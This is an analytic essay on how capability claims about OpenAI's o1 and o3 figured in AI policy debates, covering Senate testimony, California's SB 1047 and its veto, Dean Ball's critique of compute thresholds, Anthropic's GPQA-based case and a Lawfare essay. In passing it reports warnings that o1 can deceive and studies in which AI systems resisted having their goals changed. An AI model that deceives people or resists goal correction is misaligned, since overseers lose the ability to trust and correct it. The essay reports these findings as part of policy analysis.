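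The score still depends heavily on how people run the model. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with a single try at each of three past IOI tasks, and the model scored below the average contestant on two of them. As with the AIME scores, a medal means little without the number of attempts, which Saunders did not give.

### The biological claim

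Saunders told the senators that o1 was "capable of helping experts in planning to reproduce a known biological threat". His statement closely follows the September edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, which covers o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini.

Under its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in several areas, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For CBRN weapons, a "medium" model gives experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. A "high" model gives that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. The policy did not allow OpenAI to release a model that it still rated "high" after adding safeguards.

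OpenAI rated both models "medium", and people in California soon used that rating in the fight over SB 1047. The company based the rating partly on a comparison in which 44 biology experts judged answers to questions about making biological threats. For accuracy, they preferred answers from a version of o1-preview without safety training to strong answers by human experts 72% of the time. They preferred GPT-4o's answers about half the time. All six biologists who used o1-preview for a week found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, though it often made up citations.

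Saunders's opening statement left out OpenAI's qualifications. OpenAI wrote that the risk was limited because such experts already know a great deal, and that the models did not enable non-experts to create a threat, because that takes hands-on laboratory skill. Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) for Tech Policy Press records that Saunders did distinguish experts from novices later in the hearing. He described help for novices as a danger of future "high" models, for which he thought OpenAI was not ready.

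Saunders's claim that o1 was the "first system" to show such steps is true of OpenAI's own models and ratings, since the company had rated GPT-4o "low", but OpenAI's scale cannot show how o1 compared with other companies' models.

Whether o1-preview could help a novice was less certain than OpenAI made it sound. The company was still developing laboratory tests and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an employee of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that such tests can rule out a danger only under two conditions. The test must be clearly easier than helping a novice, and the model must clearly fail it. The post finds that o1-preview did not clearly fail two of the three:

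- On fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the final o1-preview scored 81%. Human experts with internet access had scored about 79%.
- On practical know-how that is rarely written down, a near-final version scored 69%. OpenAI did not report how experts did.
- On planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA, it scored 39%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. This is a real gap, but the test has little to do with coaching a beginner in a laboratory.

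OpenAI filled in some of the missing comparisons in December, in the system card for the full o1. On the know-how test, the models beat the median expert's 57% but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus. On a harder version of the protocol test, with written answers instead of multiple choice, all the models scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. Outside specialists also tried 34 scenarios for designing new chemical or biological weapons, and found that the models gave no significant help beyond existing resources. These results make OpenAI's "medium" rating more credible, but OpenAI published them almost three months after releasing o1-preview.

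### What the argument needed from o1

OpenAI looked for the dangerous ability behind the biological rating, found it and published it, so the rating does not show a developer missing such an ability. The September system card contains better support for Saunders's worry, but he did not cite it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, received o1-preview on 3 September and had to finish testing by 9 September. It could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities, because a little work on the software around the model had raised its performance substantially.

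The medal supports only the forecast that AGI might be three years away, and even a real gold medal would be weak evidence for that. Contest problems are short and self-contained, and a computer can grade the answers. OpenAI defines AGI by the ability to do most jobs, which involve long stretches of work with unclear goals. On METR's tasks, which take many steps on a computer, o1-preview did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model already on sale.

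The forecast also seems to be older than o1. When Blumenthal invited predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders said he had seen at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, though it would probably take longer. He said he left OpenAI because it did not take that possibility seriously. He added that the country would need rules even if the danger was five or ten years away. His forecast at the hearing was much more cautious than his prepared statement sounds, since the statement puts the medal and the three-year date together.

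Saunders based his case for new law mostly on what he had seen at OpenAI. He said that hundreds of engineers could at times have bypassed the company's controls and taken its most advanced models, that OpenAI often set release dates before deciding how much safety work to do, and that it required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or else lose their equity. Third-party testing, oversight and whistleblower protection all address these problems. His argument is somewhat less urgent without the medal, but its main support remains.

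Saunders relied on only two parts of the capability-leap argument, that o1 was a leap and that the leap was relevant to dangerous abilities. He made no claim about pretraining or about whether o1 had improved without a larger training run, and he did not mention training compute or compute thresholds. He told Blumenthal that developers should test their systems for dangerous abilities and face extra requirements only when a system has them. A law like this would not depend on compute, so it could cover a model like o1 however OpenAI had trained it, but lawmakers would still have to decide which models need testing.

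### The press and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* quoted the medal claim in full and presented it as evidence from o1's performance in competitions. It mentioned neither the 213 points nor the 10,000 submissions, so its readers could not tell that the medal was hypothetical. The day before the hearing, Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) had misreported the biological rating more seriously, describing help for experts with planning as an ability to make weapons. Saunders's wording was much closer to OpenAI's.

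The testimony had little visible effect on the legislative framework that Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had already drafted. Blumenthal said the framework would license companies that develop high-risk AI, require transparency and watermarks, set up an independent oversight body, and make companies liable for harm. Saunders endorsed the oversight body and the transparency rules, which the senators had proposed before o1 existed.

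Blumenthal told the witnesses that he hoped to have the text of a bill "very, very shortly". He and his colleagues did not question Saunders about the programming contest. Blumenthal asked about whistleblowers and called it "really important" that existing protections might not cover an employee who reports a dangerous but legal practice.

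## o1 in the fight over California's SB 1047

The California legislature passed SB 1047 two weeks before OpenAI announced o1, so the model played no part in the votes. The Assembly approved the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate followed 30 to 9 the next day. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. During those 17 days, when the decision was Newsom's alone, both supporters and opponents of the bill cited o1 in their arguments.

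### What the bill would have required

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms", such as the spread of chemical or biological weapons, events with mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, listed the main duties the day before o1 appeared. A developer would have had to:

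- protect the model against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification;
- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version, and review it every year;
- keep the ability to shut down any covered model it controlled;
- assess, before using or releasing a model, whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to avoid one;
- hire an outside auditor each year and report safety incidents.

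The state attorney general could have sued for damages or a court order and, in limited cases such as actual harm to people or property, for civil penalties. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, thought its duties were lighter than they sounded. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* he wrote that most of them amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks such as biological weapons. Supporters who cited o1 were therefore relying on safety tests from one of the bill's opponents.

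### Yoshua Bengio before and after o1

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, was among the bill's best-known supporters. He and Geoffrey Hinton both won the Turing Award and did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In a letter of 7 August signed with others, they called SB 1047 an important and reasonable first step (Bengio and Hinton, 2024).

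Bengio gave his reasons at greater length on 15 August in Fortune. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), an op-ed that Wiener's office helped to arrange, he argued that:

- companies should not be able to "grade their own homework", which the public does not accept in medicine, aviation or food;
- leading AI companies had already promised to do much of what the bill asked, and a law would hold all of them to the same promises;
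- Congress was gridlocked, so a state had to act;
- a developer cannot take back a model once it has released the weights for anyone to download;
- the $100 million condition protected start-ups and smaller companies.

None of these reasons depends on a particular model. Bengio wrote about risks that experts could foresee and about models "much more advanced than those that exist today".

By 13 September, when Slashdot carried *OpenAI Acknowledges New Models Increase Risk of Misuse To Create Bioweapons* (2024), the press was reporting that OpenAI had rated o1 "medium" for biological and similar risks, the highest rating it had ever given a model. The Financial Times asked experts about it. According to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk*, which relayed the newspaper's report, Bengio pointed to the urgency of legislation like SB 1047. Firstpost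 gave a similar account and added his warning that the risks would grow as models came closer to AGI unless developers put strong safety measures in place. Both outlets paraphrased him, so the substance of his statement is better established than its wording.

Bengio also emailed a statement to Business Insider, which quoted it in *AI 'godfather' says OpenAI's new model may be able to deceive* (2024). He said o1 had a "far superior ability to reason than its predecessors", called the ability to deceive very dangerous, and asked for much stronger safety tests.

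Bengio held the same position in August and September, but by September he had new evidence. In August a sceptic could reply that the danger was hypothetical. In September Bengio could cite OpenAI's own published finding about biological weapons. This was more relevant than an exam score because the bill named biological weapons among its harms. But the "medium" rating meant only that the models could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat, which is far short of creating a weapon that causes mass casualties. OpenAI had also run the tests and published the rating voluntarily, which could suggest that no law was needed. Bengio's August argument already covers that objection, since a company can drop a voluntary practice at any time.

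Bengio's harder problem was that SB 1047 almost certainly did not cover o1. In August he had praised the bill for reaching only the largest and most expensive models, but his best evidence for passing it now came from a model that was probably too small to be covered. o1 strengthened the case for some law on dangerous capabilities, but it also weakened the case for using size to identify dangerous models.

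Bengio did not mention o1 in his public reply to Newsom, though it would have been a natural place to bring up the "medium" rating. Newsom had said in mid-September that he was worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry and was weighing "demonstrable" risks against hypothetical ones. Bengio replied that AI was rapidly getting better at abilities that make hacking, biological attacks and loss of control more likely, and that California should not wait for a catastrophe. Mowshowitz reprinted the reply in *AI #82*, an issue of his weekly newsletter that opened with the release of o1.

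The bill's author and sponsors also made general arguments about progress. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener quoted Hinton, who said that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would come. *AI Safety Newsletter #42*, published by the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill, covered both the veto and o1. It reported o1's "medium" rating and explained that future models might get past the limits on pretraining by spending more compute when they answer. The bill's threshold did not count that compute.

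### Dean Ball's case against regulating models

Dean Ball drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts in *An Extraordinary Alien*, an essay in his policy newsletter, Hyperdimensional. It came out the week after OpenAI announced o1, while the bill was still awaiting Newsom's decision.

Compute thresholds spare start-ups by placing fairly light duties on the largest models. Ball thought the reasoning behind them relied on the assumptions that making a model bigger is the only significant way to make it more capable, and that training compute determines what a model can do.

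Ball thought o1 disproved the first assumption and complicated the second, because OpenAI had improved its models by teaching them to reason instead of making them bigger. He was especially struck by o1-mini. It answered so quickly that he suspected it was quite small, yet it beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest of Meta's Llama models on the AIME. He reasoned that a future version with dangerous coding skills could stay under every proposed threshold.

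Ball then considered how a government could respond if a model's danger depends partly on inference compute. It could try to police inference, but it would have to monitor everyone's use of language models or make developers and cloud companies do so. This would reduce privacy, and Ball expected it to push people towards AI services that the state could not regulate. The government could instead extend its rules to smaller models, but that would put the burden back on the start-ups that lawmakers had wanted to spare. He concluded that regulating models in advance of harm "might not work at all".

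He proposed to regulate what people do with AI instead, and to make society more resilient to the risks. His examples were technical standards, a coherent approach to liability, public computing infrastructure and digital infrastructure to counter deepfakes. He also wanted new ways for governments to see what was happening in AI without invading privacy or burdening developers.

Ball accepted that future models would pose real risks and that these might require government action. He described the biological rating fairly, as some help for experts, though he called it "moderate" instead of "medium". Like Bengio, he had reached his conclusion before o1, having advised against regulating models since he began writing on the subject. He reminded readers that he had predicted that compute thresholds would fail.

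### Testing Ball's claims about compute

Ball wrote that he would be surprised if o1-preview or o1-mini crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047 and President Biden's executive order, or the threshold of 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. He presented this as a suspicion, since nobody outside OpenAI knew how large the models were.

For SB 1047 and the executive order he was very probably right. By outside estimates, pretraining for models of that generation took around 10^25 operations, and RL for early reasoning models added less than 20%. The total is at most about 1.2 × 10^25, so the estimates would have to be about eight times too low for o1 to reach the American threshold of 10^26.

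Ball's guess about the EU is about as likely to be wrong as right, at least for o1-preview. If pretraining took exactly 10^25 operations, any RL would have carried the total over the threshold, because the EU counts cumulative training compute. If pretraining took 8 × 10^24, even 20% more for RL would have left the total just under, at 9.6 × 10^24. The public estimates are too rough to tell these cases apart. His guess is more likely to be right for o1-mini if it was as small as he thought, but OpenAI has not published its size either. He also noted that the EU has other ways of classifying a model as a systemic risk, so o1 could have been classified as one even if it fell below the threshold.

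Kohler points out that SB 1047 would also have had a state agency update the computing threshold as technology and standards changed. But lowering the threshold alone would not have brought cheaper models under the bill, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train.

Ball overstated some of the technical record. He wrote that OpenAI had improved its models without "simply throwing more training compute at them", and he discussed only the gains from longer thinking. But the gains from RL also took training compute. A threshold that counted RL would therefore have kept some connection to capability, and that connection would have grown stronger as companies used more compute for RL. Ball also claimed, without giving a source, that the models ranked among the top 10,000 or so people on Earth on certain mathematics tests. OpenAI's nearest claim was that the full o1, which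 it had not yet released, would place among the top 500 students in the United States.

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, read the model differently. In *AI #82* he wrote that o1 was still a GPT-4-level model in raw intelligence but used a great deal of inference to work around its limits in fields such as logic and mathematics. If he was right, training compute was still a reasonable guide to a model's general ability, and o1 was an exception in fields where long reasoning helps. Ball's own caveats fit this reading. He noted that o1-preview and o1-mini did notably worse than GPT-4o on many ordinary prompts and made no notable progress on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

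### Does regulating inference mean surveillance?

Ball's argument about surveillance is weaker than his argument about thresholds. A regulator can find out what a model can do with a lot of thinking without watching its users. The developer can run the model at its longest thinking setting, with many samples, before releasing it, and the regulator can ask for the results. SB 1047 already required an assessment before release, and OpenAI had tested o1-preview on biological questions without monitoring anybody.

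Testing before release has limits. Customers can get more out of a model than its developer did by building software around it, as METR found in its few days with o1-preview. Nobody can keep testing a downloadable model as thousands of people modify it. A regulator still has to decide which developers must test, which raises Ball's question about smaller models again. These limits are a reason to expect some dangerous models to slip through, but they do not show that the government would have to choose between monitoring everyone and leaving models alone.

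Ball offered his alternative proposals as a beginning, but most were not aimed at the catastrophes that SB 1047 was about. Liability rules might make a company more careful about biological or cyber misuse, while public computing infrastructure and protection against deepfakes would do little to stop either.

### What happened to his forecasts

Ball made several forecasts that later events can check:

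| Forecast in September 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company would produce a similar model within a few months | Correct. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with AIME scores close to o1's |
| The method would become publicly understood | Correct. DeepSeek described its RL training in detail, and MiniMax, NVIDIA and Microsoft built reasoning models too |
| GPT-5 would arrive in the coming months and dwarf GPT-4 in size | Doubtful on both counts. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5 |

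R1 is better evidence for Ball's position than o1 was, because DeepSeek published its costs, about $6 million in chip rental for the base model and further training. SB 1047 would have applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, but a developer that spent so little would have fallen far below its $100 million threshold. With o1, Ball had to guess that a strong reasoning model could escape the bill, but four months later anyone could check this against DeepSeek's figures.

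Ball's mistake about GPT-5 also helps his argument. He expected the largest training runs to keep producing the best models, and governments to be able to see those runs. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, thresholds have a problem even with the large, familiar companies he thought they would still catch.

R1 is limited evidence for this argument for two reasons. It matched o1 on mathematics, which reveals little about its abilities in weapons or hacking. DeepSeek's base model had also learned from text written by OpenAI's models, so a cheap successor may still depend on an expensive predecessor. A law that covers only the expensive model would apply when a new ability first appears, but it would not stop that ability from spreading.

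### Newsom's veto message

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention o1, OpenAI's rating or any particular model, but it makes a point similar to Ball's. Newsom described the key question as whether to set the threshold by the cost and number of computations behind a model, or to evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of these factors. He wrote that by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. The Los Angeles Times highlighted this passage in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

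Ball argued that a general-purpose model such as o1 can improve through reasoning without getting larger. Newsom wrote about "specialised" models and did not mention reasoning, RL or inference. His words describe a small model trained on biological data at least as well as they describe o1. Biden's order had already set a much lower threshold for such models eleven months before o1's release, so Newsom could have made the same argument without o1.

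Newsom and Ball also came to different conclusions about the law. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He wanted a law that took account of where and how people use a system and drew on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities. Ball doubted that regulating models in advance could work at all.

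Newsom's objections imply that the bill was both too narrow and too broad. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is a law that covers more models. But he also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. A law based on each system's actual risks could in principle answer both complaints. It would also require someone to assess many more systems, which was the burden Ball had warned about.

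The order of events does not show that o1 influenced the veto. Newsom had given other reasons for hesitating, including the effect on California's AI industry and his preference for dealing with demonstrable risks. OpenAI's biological risk rating for o1 was a developer's own evidence of a risk he might have called hypothetical, but he did not mention it. Neither Bengio's use of o1 nor Ball's appears in the veto message.

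The governor's advisers later took up the kind of progress that o1 represented. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) published statements from Berkeley and Stanford academics offering to help with scientific advice on AI policy. The expert report that followed in June 2025 found that AI capabilities had "rapidly advanced" since the veto. It pointed to models that solve complex problems by taking more time to process information, and warned that the same advances could make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and acquire chemical or biological weapons. Bengio made his case to the legislature again in slides for an Assembly committee, *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which presented benchmark results as a trend towards AGI. Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

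## Anthropic's call for regulation and the GPQA science scores

On 31 October 2024, a month after Newsom's veto, Anthropic asked governments to regulate frontier AI within eighteen months. Its post *The case for targeted regulation* cited o1's score on the GPQA science questions as the latest evidence that models were getting closer to being useful to weapon-makers.

### What Anthropic asked for

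Since September 2023 Anthropic has followed its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds and commits the company to stronger safety and security measures when a model reaches one. Anthropic wanted laws to build on such policies, and named three elements:

- **Transparency.** Companies should publish a policy of this kind, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and there should be some way to verify what they publish.
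- **Incentives.** A company could publish a very weak policy, so the law should reward good ones. Regulators might specify the threats a policy must address or the standard it must meet. Anthropic was unsure which mechanism would work best.
- **Simplicity and focus.** Rules should be narrow and easy to follow, because burdensome ones would discredit the effort to prevent catastrophes.

Anthropic preferred a federal law, but feared that Congress would be too slow and accepted state laws as a backstop. It had been positive about SB 1047 overall but called the bill imperfect.

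Anthropic rejected regulating uses instead of models, an approach Dean Ball had favoured in September. It argued that companies sell ChatGPT and Claude as general products, so a regulator cannot anticipate every misuse. It added that the base model is the easiest thing to track, because it takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. o1 weakens that last point, because tracking base models does not reveal what a company later adds with reinforcement learning.

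Anthropic did not explain why it chose an eighteen-month deadline. About a year earlier, it had warned that models might pose real cyber and CBRN risks within two to three years, that is, between late 2025 and late 2026. The deadline, the end of April 2026, falls in the middle of that period.

### How much the argument needed o1

For cyberattacks, Anthropic relied on the software engineering test SWE-bench, where the best score had risen from 1.96% to 49% in a year, and the scores it cited did not include o1's. For CBRN weapons, it cited a finding by the UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, that several models answered science questions about as well as PhD-level experts. It also said its own testers had seen continued progress, but gave no figures. The only public numbers it gave for CBRN weapons were scores on GPQA Diamond, which rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 59.4% for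 Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 77.3% for o1 in September. Human experts scored 81.2%.

Anthropic treated o1's score as the latest point on a rising trend. It argued that models would probably give more help to weapon-makers as scores rose, and that lawmakers needed time to prepare. It made no claim about how OpenAI had achieved the score and did not mention pretraining.

Adding a score that Anthropic left out helps show how much o1 matters. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's safety and performance document for its March 2024 models, reports a score of 50.4% for Claude 3 Opus. With that score included, the best score rose by about 3 points a month both from November to March and from March to June, then by 6 points a month from June to o1.

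At the earlier pace of 3 points a month, the best score in September would have been about 68%. o1 scored 9 points higher, consistent with the "big spike around o1" described in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*. But at that pace, some model would have reached the expert level of 81% around January 2025 anyway. Extrapolating from three scores is crude, but it suggests that o1 brought expert-level scores forward by only a few months. Anthropic's case for acting within eighteen months would have been nearly as strong without o1.

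### Whether the three scores are comparable

Developers had tested the three models in different ways, and other published scores for the same or closely related models differ by several points:

| Date | Model | Score Anthropic cited | Other published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 (Anthropic did not name it) | 38.8% | 35.7%, with no worked examples in the prompt |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | 67.2%, with five worked examples and a vote among 32 samples |
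| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | 78.0%, with a vote among 64 samples; 73.3% for o1-preview |

Anthropic quoted Claude's lower score from its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, which was the right one to compare with o1's single-sample score. But OpenAI had run o1 at its maximum thinking setting, so o1 could spend far more compute on each question. If Claude is also given more compute, by voting over multiple samples, the gap between the models shrinks from 18 points to 11.

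Customers could not yet use the full o1, so among models on sale the rise from June to September was only about 14 points.

The o1 score itself appears sound. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran o1 on GPQA five times at Microsoft Research and found an average between 76% and 78%. Epoch AI also compared eight developers' reported GPQA scores with its own tests and found no significant differences, though it did not check o1.

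GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% as the testers changed the prompt and settings, a spread too small to be statistically significant. The rises in Anthropic's series are much larger than this noise, but the 4-point gap between o1 and the experts, about eight questions, is not much larger.

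Balachandran and colleagues also report that GPT-4o would come within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average if it got five attempts at each question and a perfect judge picked the best. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o knew the answers, or that o1's gain was small, because GPQA questions have four choices and five random guesses would include the right answer about 76% of the time.

### Two scores for human experts

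Anthropic put human experts above o1, while OpenAI had announced that o1 beat them. The companies were using different experts.

Anthropic's 81.2% comes from the experts who checked the questions when the benchmark was made. On the full set of 448 questions, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled non-experts, who had unlimited web access and spent over half an hour per question on average, scored 34%. The benchmark's makers then built the Diamond set from questions on which the experts agreed and most non-experts failed.

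That selection raises the expert score because questions that had confused these same experts were more likely to be dropped. They still score below 100%, so the Diamond set must include some questions that an expert first got wrong. New experts would probably score lower on it.

OpenAI instead compared o1 with experts it had recruited itself. In late 2025 it gave the expert baseline as 70%, which is probably these recruits' score. o1 scored 77.3%, between 70% and 81.2%, so each claim is correct against its own baseline. OpenAI's baseline is better for comparing a model with a typical specialist, because nobody had used the recruits' answers to choose the questions.

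In its March 2024 document, Anthropic had more cautiously given a range of 60% to 80% for expert scores. In October it chose a baseline of 81.2%, which made o1 look less impressive than OpenAI's 70% would have. With OpenAI's figure, Anthropic could have written that o1-preview, a model on sale, had already passed the experts.

### Most of the gain was in physics and chemistry

The average also hides which sciences improved. OpenAI published single-sample scores by subject, and Balachandran and colleagues give the number of questions in each:

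| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Contribution to the overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 14.5 points |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 11.5 points |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 0.7 points |

Biology is the GPQA subject most relevant to engineered pandemics, but it accounts for less than one of the 27 points separating o1 from GPT-4o. The biology score is based on only 19 questions, too few to measure much. When OpenAI chose each answer by a vote among 64 samples, GPT-4o got 12 of the 19 right, o1 got 13 and o1-preview got 14.

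Chemistry scores improved a great deal, which matters for chemical weapons, but o1 still missed over a third of the chemistry questions. Balachandran and colleagues found that every reasoning model they tested did more than 25% better in physics than in chemistry or biology. They suggest that many physics problems break down into simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on specialised knowledge. The models wrote more on chemistry questions without becoming more accurate. A rise driven by mathematical reasoning is weak evidence about biological weapons, where practical knowledge matters more.

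### From exam scores to weapons

Anthropic wrote that the added help from a frontier model, compared with existing software and the internet, was "still relatively small" but growing rapidly. It expected the potential for misuse to follow a trend similar to that of GPQA scores, but it did not claim that a high score makes a model dangerous.

Anthropic's own testing shows that a high GPQA score does not necessarily mean a model is dangerous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a new record on GPQA when Anthropic released it, but Anthropic rated it at safety level 2, meaning that it did not pose a risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic ran a range of safety tests on the model even though it had stayed below the fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better training methods) that would have triggered Anthropic's full set of dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI similarly rated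 o1 only "medium" for CBRN risk.

The best public test of whether models' exam scores translate into help with laboratory work came in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with the internet alone, much the same comparison that Anthropic had made. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

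Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells, the easiest core task, where 69% succeeded against 55%, although the difference just missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Across all the tasks combined, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

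By then, models in the trial had passed even the higher expert baseline. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants could use from the start, scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests. The help it and its rivals gave to beginners was modest and uncertain. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations:

- Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and people could not always tell.
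- Much laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users lost some confidence in the models between the second week and the eighth.

The trial does not rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so the results do not show whether anyone could run a whole project alone. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could change it.

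This evidence supports Anthropic's statement that the added help was small. It cannot show whether the help was growing rapidly, because it covers one group of models in one summer. GPQA was also becoming less useful for tracking progress, since the 92% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 in late 2025 leaves later models little room to improve.

### What followed by the deadline, and the 2026 proposal

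Anthropic got part of what it had asked for within its eighteen-month deadline. California and New York passed transparency laws in 2025 and Illinois did so in early 2026, all with Anthropic's support. These laws required companies to publish their safety practices. Congress had not passed a national standard by the deadline. Two months later, Anthropic was still asking for routine outside verification, proposing that independent evaluators review developers' tests and risk reports.

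Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, goes much further than the 2024 post. It would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines tied to a company's global revenue. It also calls for binding security standards.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the change in an essay with the same title. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Transparency rules, he argued, would provide evidence for better laws later. He accepted much of what SB 1047's opponents had argued, but used it as a reason to begin with disclosure.

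Amodei thinks there is now evidence of danger, and it comes from cybersecurity rather than science exam scores. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in 2026, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. On biology, Amodei wrote only that the risks "may soon follow". By Anthropic's account, then, the cyber danger appeared within the two to three years it had predicted, but the biological danger, of which the GPQA scores were meant to be an early sign, had not yet clearly appeared. Anthropic is judging its own product and has a commercial interest in how regulators respond.

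Anthropic's 2026 proposal also has a compute threshold, which its 2024 post did not. It would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Outside estimates put o1's training compute close to 10^25 FLOP, so o1, which had the highest GPQA score in Anthropic's 2024 series, could have fallen on either side of the threshold.

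## The Lawfare essay on o3 and the ARC-AGI score

Anthropic had treated o1 as continuing an upward trend, but three legal scholars saw o3 as a break with everything before it. On 23 December 2024, three days after OpenAI announced o3, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib (2024) published *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* on the legal website Lawfare. They argued that AGI would arrive and that the remaining question was whether governments would be ready for it. Their main evidence was a single benchmark result, o3's score of 87.5% on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

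### The argument and the recommendations

ARC-AGI tests whether a system can work out a rule it has not seen before, which earlier language models mostly failed to do. o3 scored above the 85% that the essay gives as human performance. From this, Frazier and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had found a new way to scale AI, through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, just as many commentators were declaring a plateau. They expected other developers to copy it and costs to fall, and noted that experts had underestimated GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

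They did not claim that o3 was AGI, and wrote that whether it met an academic definition was "largely irrelevant" because it already raised the practical concerns people associate with AGI. They cited as signs of danger o1's higher scores on questions about laboratory know-how and two December studies in which AI systems sometimes resisted having their goals changed. Nobody had yet published safety tests of o3 itself, and they admitted they did not know how much it could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

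Frazier and colleagues wrote that self-governance by AI companies would not be enough, and asked for action on three fronts:

- **Frameworks in advance.** Governments should guide AI development before it crosses critical thresholds, with rules flexible enough to change as capabilities do. Congress had mostly reacted to each breakthrough after it happened.
- **Global coordination.** Several countries are developing AI at once, so uncoordinated rules could either set off a race to the bottom on safety or split into incompatible regimes that hold back useful work.
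- **Economic and social preparation.** Congress and agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission should plan for changes in the labour market. The authors named education, support for displaced workers and ways to spread the benefits of AI widely.

They said all three proposals depend on gathering information, increasing transparency and winning public support. They did not specify the critical thresholds, which models a framework should cover or what a developer would have to do. The proposals are much vaguer than those Anthropic made two months earlier, so it is hard to say what o3's score changes about them, and a reader could accept all three without knowing about ARC-AGI.

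The essay's evidence against self-governance was also weaker than it looked. The essay said that Sam Altman had preferred to wait for a federal testing framework before releasing another reasoning model, but had then gone ahead with o3's "launch". However, OpenAI only announced o3 that December and did not release a version to the public until April.

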